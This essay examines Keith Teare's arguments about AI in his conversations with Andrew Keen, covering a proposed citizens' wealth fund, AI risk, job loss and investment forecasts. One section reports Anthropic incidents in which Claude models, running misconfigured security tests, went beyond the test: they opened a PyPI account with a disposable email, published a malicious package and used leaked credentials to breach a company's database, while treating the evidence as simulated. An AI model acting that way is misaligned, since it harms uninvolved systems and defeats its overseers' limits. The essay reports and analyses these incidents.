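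The Human Wealth Fund, from July 2026, is a more definite answer. In *Who Owns Intelligence?*, Keen explains it through Teare's comparison of a company that charges for intelligence to one that seizes the world's water and sells it back in plastic bottles. Teare argues that nobody can own intelligence because it is the sum of humanity's common experience. He still approves of private companies selling it and thinks they do this better than governments. In return, he wants every important AI company to put some of its equity into a fund for all citizens, modeled on Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

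The comparison is inexact because bottling water removes it from the river, while a book is still there after a company has trained a model on it. Teare's case is therefore stronger as a claim for payment than as a complaint about theft: people supplied something valuable and should share in what the companies made from it. Even then, it isn't obvious why the citizens of one country should be paid for the experience of all humanity.

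Norway is also an awkward model. Its fund gets its money from taxes on oil companies and the state's stakes in oil fields, and the government spends part of the returns through the national budget instead of paying citizens individually. Alaska's much smaller oil fund does pay citizens individually, and is closer to what Keen describes.

Keen doubted that America could learn much from a small country that dislikes great personal wealth. He also pointed out that the technology leaders were barely speaking to each other, that Altman and Amodei were busy preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the Trump administration would presumably have to coordinate the fund. He advised people to read the fine print of anything Silicon Valley gives away.

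Some of the companies were more willing than Keen suggests. In April 2026, OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" of its own, which could pay citizens directly. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry estimates of 1% to 5% for the donated stake. A bill from Sanders would make contributions compulsory and set the figure at 50%. Keen also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had offered 50%, which is hard to reconcile with Fortune's estimates. As Keen describes it, Teare's fund sets no percentage and has no means of enforcement.

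This omission matters because Teare distrusts the state. If contributions are voluntary, the fund depends on the generosity of companies he accuses of manipulating the law for their own benefit, but if they are compulsory, the state has to collect them. Even OpenAI's donation would probably need Congress to authorise the government to hold the shares, according to Fortune, unless a government-affiliated body took them. Teare had himself noticed, on Keen On America, that both America and China were moving towards state involvement in "procuring and distributing wealth", and his fund would be another step in that direction.

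Still, the fund fits his principles better than the institute does. Keen calls him "Hayekian", after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner can gather the knowledge spread among millions of people. Hayek accepted a guaranteed minimum income because paying people doesn't require anyone to plan what they make or buy. A fund can likewise hold shares without telling a company what to build. An institute that plans how AI will benefit society has the problem Hayek described, even with Musk and Altman on its committee.

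The fund has a different problem, which follows from Teare's own argument about moats. If every citizen owned part of OpenAI and Anthropic, a government that let a newcomer ruin them would also make its own voters poorer. Altman says a public stake would give Americans more of AI's future gains. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentioned other possible motives, such as winning over the public, pleasing President Trump or securing government contracts.

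## How do Teare's views fare in the conversations with Andrew Keen?

Andrew Keen, an Anglo-American writer and filmmaker, has made a career of criticising the technology industry. His four books on digital technology include *The Cult of the Amateur* and *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. He also has ties to the industry. He lives in San Francisco and, according to his biography on Keen On America, his wife is a vice-president at Google in charge of litigation. His show, Keen On America, began in 2010 on TechCrunch, the blog whose founding Teare and Arrington dispute, and had nearly 2,900 episodes by May 2026.

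### How the show works

It isn't clear when Teare became a weekly guest. The undated episode about AI being "unstoppable" introduces him as an ordinary guest, but by April 2023 Keen was calling their conversation regular. The conversations were still going in October 2026, when Teare said on Keen On America that everyone was about to get an AI assistant, or "digital chief of staff", just after OpenAI had unveiled one called Dot.

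Keen publishes the conversation on his Substack and the main podcast services, and Teare sends it to his subscribers as the newsletter's weekly video. They usually discuss Teare's editorial, which Keen asks him to defend, often by raising an argument made by another of that week's guests. Keen takes the sceptical side and Teare the optimistic one, though Teare is not optimistic about everything. In episode 1826 of Keen On America, he tried to separate "the hyperbole from the hysteria" in venture capitalists' enthusiasm for technology.

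Keen also writes the published summaries. Anyone who reads them instead of listening gets Teare's side of the argument from his opponent.

Both men described one conversation, about the AI race in November 2025, and their descriptions agree on the main point. The one on Teare's own podcast feed also includes some bad news for investors. Companies were adopting AI more slowly than expected, and venture money was concentrating in so few funds and companies that it created a "liquidity trap". Keen doesn't seem to have made Teare sound worse than he was that week.

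At other times Keen's paraphrase goes further than the words he quotes. In April 2026 he quoted Teare as saying "AI is not dangerous" and expanded this to mean that it isn't dangerous even "in the wrong hands". A month later Teare was arguing that the whole problem was AI being in the wrong hands.

### Jonathan Rauch's five worries

Keen was in Korea that week in May, so the usual discussion gave way to a special episode with Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. Rauch wanted to know why Teare, almost alone, thought AI was benign. Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* lists his five worries:

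- AI will disrupt the labour market.
- It will cause political upheaval.
- It will damage people's mental health and their ability to think.
- Malicious people will use it.
- It will become conscious, set its own agenda and kill everyone.

Teare answered that language models train on words, not on experience. He said they turn the words into a huge graph of probabilities of how closely each word goes with others, which they use to produce an answer one word at a time. He concluded that a model is no cleverer than a calculator and that the idea of it having awareness or a plan is a myth. Rauch replied that the brain is also made of dumb neurons, and that intelligence somehow emerges from them. Teare then said that an AI can do only what people allow it to do, and compared it to a prisoner whose jailers decide where the doors are. For example, it can send email only if it has access to email.

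Rauch's point about neurons was that simple parts can add up to something with goals. Teare replied that such a thing could be locked up, which doesn't answer Rauch. Teare may be right, but that depends on how good the locks are.

The description of the models was also out of date. Two years earlier, Teare's own newsletter had covered a model that took in pictures and sound. AI companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, setting them tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Such a model still produces its output piece by piece, but it has learned which series of steps will finish a job. This is fairly close to what people ordinarily mean by a plan, though it doesn't make the model conscious.

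Teare also told Rauch that he is suspicious of every prediction of doom, because people find ways to make money from doubt about any big technological change. His examples were nuclear power and climate change. He accepted that such fears wouldn't sell if they were unreasonable. Climate change shows the difficulty with his suspicion, since the climate has kept warming even though many people have made money from worry about it.

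The two men ended up agreeing on a good deal. Both feared that people would handle AI irresponsibly and expected serious disruption in the short term, with legal, accounting and junior consulting work already disappearing. Both also thought that politicians had nothing to say about what came next. According to Keen On, Rauch was still not entirely reassured, and with reason. Only his fifth worry requires an AI with a will of its own. The other four are about what happens when people build and use AI, so to say that "the dangers are human" is to concede them. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work and helps criminals, it is odd to call it "benign", whoever is to blame.

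### The Anthropic incidents

Better evidence about the locks came four months later, in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Each test required the model to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly, and the models were on the open internet.

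The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5 and bears directly on Teare's example of email. The model had a route to the internet but had not been given an email address, which it needed to open an account at PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It first looked for ways to pay for a phone number to register an address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. It opened the account, published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, and used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

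Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was simulated. To test that, Anthropic restarted the model from points during the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic called the two faults "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", the latter meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

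Teare has a good reply, since people mistakenly connected the models to the internet, told them to attack something without specifying which systems were off limits, and ran the tests without the safeguards that come with the released models. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, and in these incidents they never tried to hide what they had done. This gives Teare some support against Rauch's fifth worry, since a model that goes too far in carrying out its assigned task is not pursuing an agenda of its own.

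But the reply isn't enough to defend the broader claim. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The people had made the same mistakes in each case, so the difference must come from the models. People trained the models too, as Teare could point out, but in that sense the dangers of every machine are human, and a car with bad brakes is still dangerous.

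That July, Teare defended OpenAI by praising how quickly it caught its models' attack on Hugging Face. That defence doesn't apply to Anthropic either, because one of its four incidents happened in January 2026 and the company didn't find it until August.

### Is a life without jobs worth having?

Teare told Rauch that people would still work after jobs disappeared. Earlier that month, his editorial "Civilization: What Is Worth Doing" had described the world he had in mind, in which everyone has food and heating, nobody has to work for a living, and government shrinks until people hardly notice it. In early 2025 he had already said on Keen On America that government should naturally have less to do as abundance grows.

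Keen said a society in which people may work if they choose sounded "incredibly boring" and that he wouldn't want to live there. Teare replied that some things would always be scarce, and that Germans would still put their towels out at dawn to claim the best places on the beach. Teare's joke is a better answer than it looks. Boredom is a weak objection to such a society, since people could still work, and Keen, who records an interview nearly every day, would presumably go on doing so. The harder problem is who provides food and heating once most people have no wages to pay for them.

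That problem came up in August, when Teare attacked the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A few days earlier, Acemoglu had argued in *The Atlantic* for steering AI away from excessive automation and towards "pro-worker AI" (*Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, 2026). Teare called this "complete bullshit" and a "fetishization of workers", according to Keen's *Let Them Eat Intelligence*. Teare grew up on a council estate in Yorkshire, and Keen says his lifelong ambition was to get out of the working class. Teare thought the end of the working class was something to celebrate. He finally said "Allow it to happen" after Keen had asked three times what government should do in the meantime.

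Acemoglu's position is more moderate than this suggests. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) says automation is "not immoral or intrinsically undesirable". A technology is pro-worker, in the paper's definition, if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. The paper illustrates the distinction with imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft. One guides an untrained person so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. Another helps a trained mechanic diagnose faults, deal with regulations and practise on realistic cases, so the mechanic's training remains useful.

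Acemoglu and colleagues think the market will produce too many tools that replace expertise and too few that add to it, because leading firms expect to earn more from replacement and the AI field treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. Keen describes their remedy as more government planning, which is only partly right. They do want public money to shape AI in health care and education, but they also propose changing a tax code that favours investment in machines, enforcing competition law and loosening occupational licensing. Teare might like the last of these proposals.

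Teare and Acemoglu disagree mainly about expertise. Teare says that knowledge "should not be trapped inside experts, institutions, or companies", so he would presumably welcome the tool for the kid with a screwdriver. Acemoglu would ask what happens to the 161,000 American aircraft mechanics, whose median pay is $79,000 partly because few other people can do their work. Both describe the same effect, but Teare considers it from the customer's point of view and Acemoglu from the mechanic's.

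Other economists have made a more careful case against Acemoglu than Teare did. Joshua Gans complained that even after reading the paper he didn't know what pro-worker AI was. AEI (2026), a free-market think tank in Washington, picks out his main point, that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Even the good tool in the aircraft example could therefore lower existing mechanics' pay if it trains new ones quickly. Acemoglu and his colleagues also expect AI to work better beside people than in place of them because it makes mistakes and can't be trusted alone. This argument becomes less convincing as the models improve.

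Teare may well be right that the jobs will go, but he hasn't justified "allow it to happen." Keen's summary ends with the former worker lacking wages, health care, housing and food, and being offered intelligence to eat. It doesn't mention the Human Wealth Fund, which Teare had proposed the month before and which is his answer to this complaint. But somebody would have to set up the fund before the wages stopped, which requires more than allowing the job losses to happen.

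### "Predestined"

Teare's most extreme claim, in Keen's *Rational Exuberance*, is that the $3 trillion going into AI can't go wrong because success is "predestined". He was answering *The Economist*, which asked in 2025 what would follow if that investment went wrong.

Teare argued that AI would add $20 trillion to the world's yearly output by 2035, and that at a multiple of 20 this would create $400 trillion in company value, far more than the $3 trillion. He was wrong to apply the multiple to output. Investors apply such multiples to profits, and output also has to cover everyone's wages. If a fifth of the $20 trillion became profit, the company value created would be $80 trillion. This is still far more than $3 trillion, so his argument holds, but only if AI adds the $20 trillion.

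Keen also reports that Teare forecasts growth of 20% a year. The world economy produces well over $100 trillion annually, so one year of such growth would add more than the entire $20 trillion in the other forecast. The two forecasts are inconsistent unless Teare meant that the 20% growth would come after 2035. Even a very large calculator would be unlikely to cause the growth in either forecast.

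Acemoglu's view of automation explains why the gains aren't guaranteed. He told Fortune (2026) that productivity rises only if machines do a task much more cheaply or much better than people, and that the cost of fitting them into a business can use up the benefit. AI may well meet that condition in many jobs, but the slow adoption that Teare's own podcast feed mentioned in November 2025 suggests that it hadn't yet done so at many companies.

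Teare's other argument was that AI as a whole is "failure-proof", because a trained model keeps its value when the company that made it goes bankrupt. He compared AI to the Channel Tunnel, a good example of a technology that survived financial collapse and later did well. But the tunnel's first shareholders lost most of their money, which is what *The Economist* was worried about. A tunnel also lasts for a century, whereas a trained model usually gives way to a better one within a year or two.

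On another occasion Teare took a different view, telling Keen On America that optimism in itself is a "false God", because hoping for a better future isn't enough and people have a responsibility to build it. It's hard to see what that responsibility is for if success is predestined.

The two claims can be reconciled if Teare means that AI's power is certain but its benefits depend on people. In the conversation about civilization, he said that "you can be confident on the potential of technology" but not about human decisions. This reading also fits the November 2025 description, where the outcome depends on how well people manage capabilities, capital and civics. The position is sensible, and Teare probably holds it. But in *Rational Exuberance*, Keen has him saying that the technology will inevitably benefit humanity, so one of them overstated the claim.

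Keen's objection in the "false God" episode is a problem even for the sensible version. He says the future depends on the whims of men like Elon Musk, who are richer than most countries. Teare can't easily dismiss this, because he thinks of history as a pyramid in which a few people at the top cause most of the change and everyone else receives it. If so, the duty to build the future falls mainly on people like Musk. If human decisions are as unreliable as Teare says, theirs are too, which is a reason for somebody to check them.

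### The imitation Keen and the book

At the end of 2024, Teare was already making AI central to his life, while for Keen it was still an "abstract promise", in the words of Keen On America. In June 2026, while Keen was away in Europe, Teare ran the show alone with a bot that imitated Keen. Keen called the bot "chillingly authentic" and thought it sounded more interesting than he did.

The bot was a good joke, but it removed the main reason for the show. Keen is useful to Teare's audience because Teare doesn't control him. Keen can ask the same question three times, as he did about government in August, and write an unflattering summary afterwards. Teare can always switch off a bot he operates, even if it copies Keen's voice and scepticism.

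The next month Teare wrote a book with AI in about a week, *Who Owns Intelligence*, named after the previous week's show. Keen suggested that AI was erasing the author, and cited the French philosopher Michel Foucault's 1966 prediction that man would vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Teare told Keen On that the book was "a realization of my individual self, not an alienation of it". Alienation is Marx's word for what happens to workers who have no control over what they make. Teare did have control, since he chose the subject and had been arguing about it for weeks. He also didn't have to write the book, which makes it a small example of the work he expects people to do in a world without jobs.

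The example favors Teare's view, however, because he already had a company, a newsletter and opinions for the AI to add to. An app he built in early 2025 without knowing Swift, Apple's programming language, is closer to what worries Acemoglu, since programmers who used to charge for knowing Swift could lose work. Teare took the app as a sign that individuals might now build significant businesses on their own.
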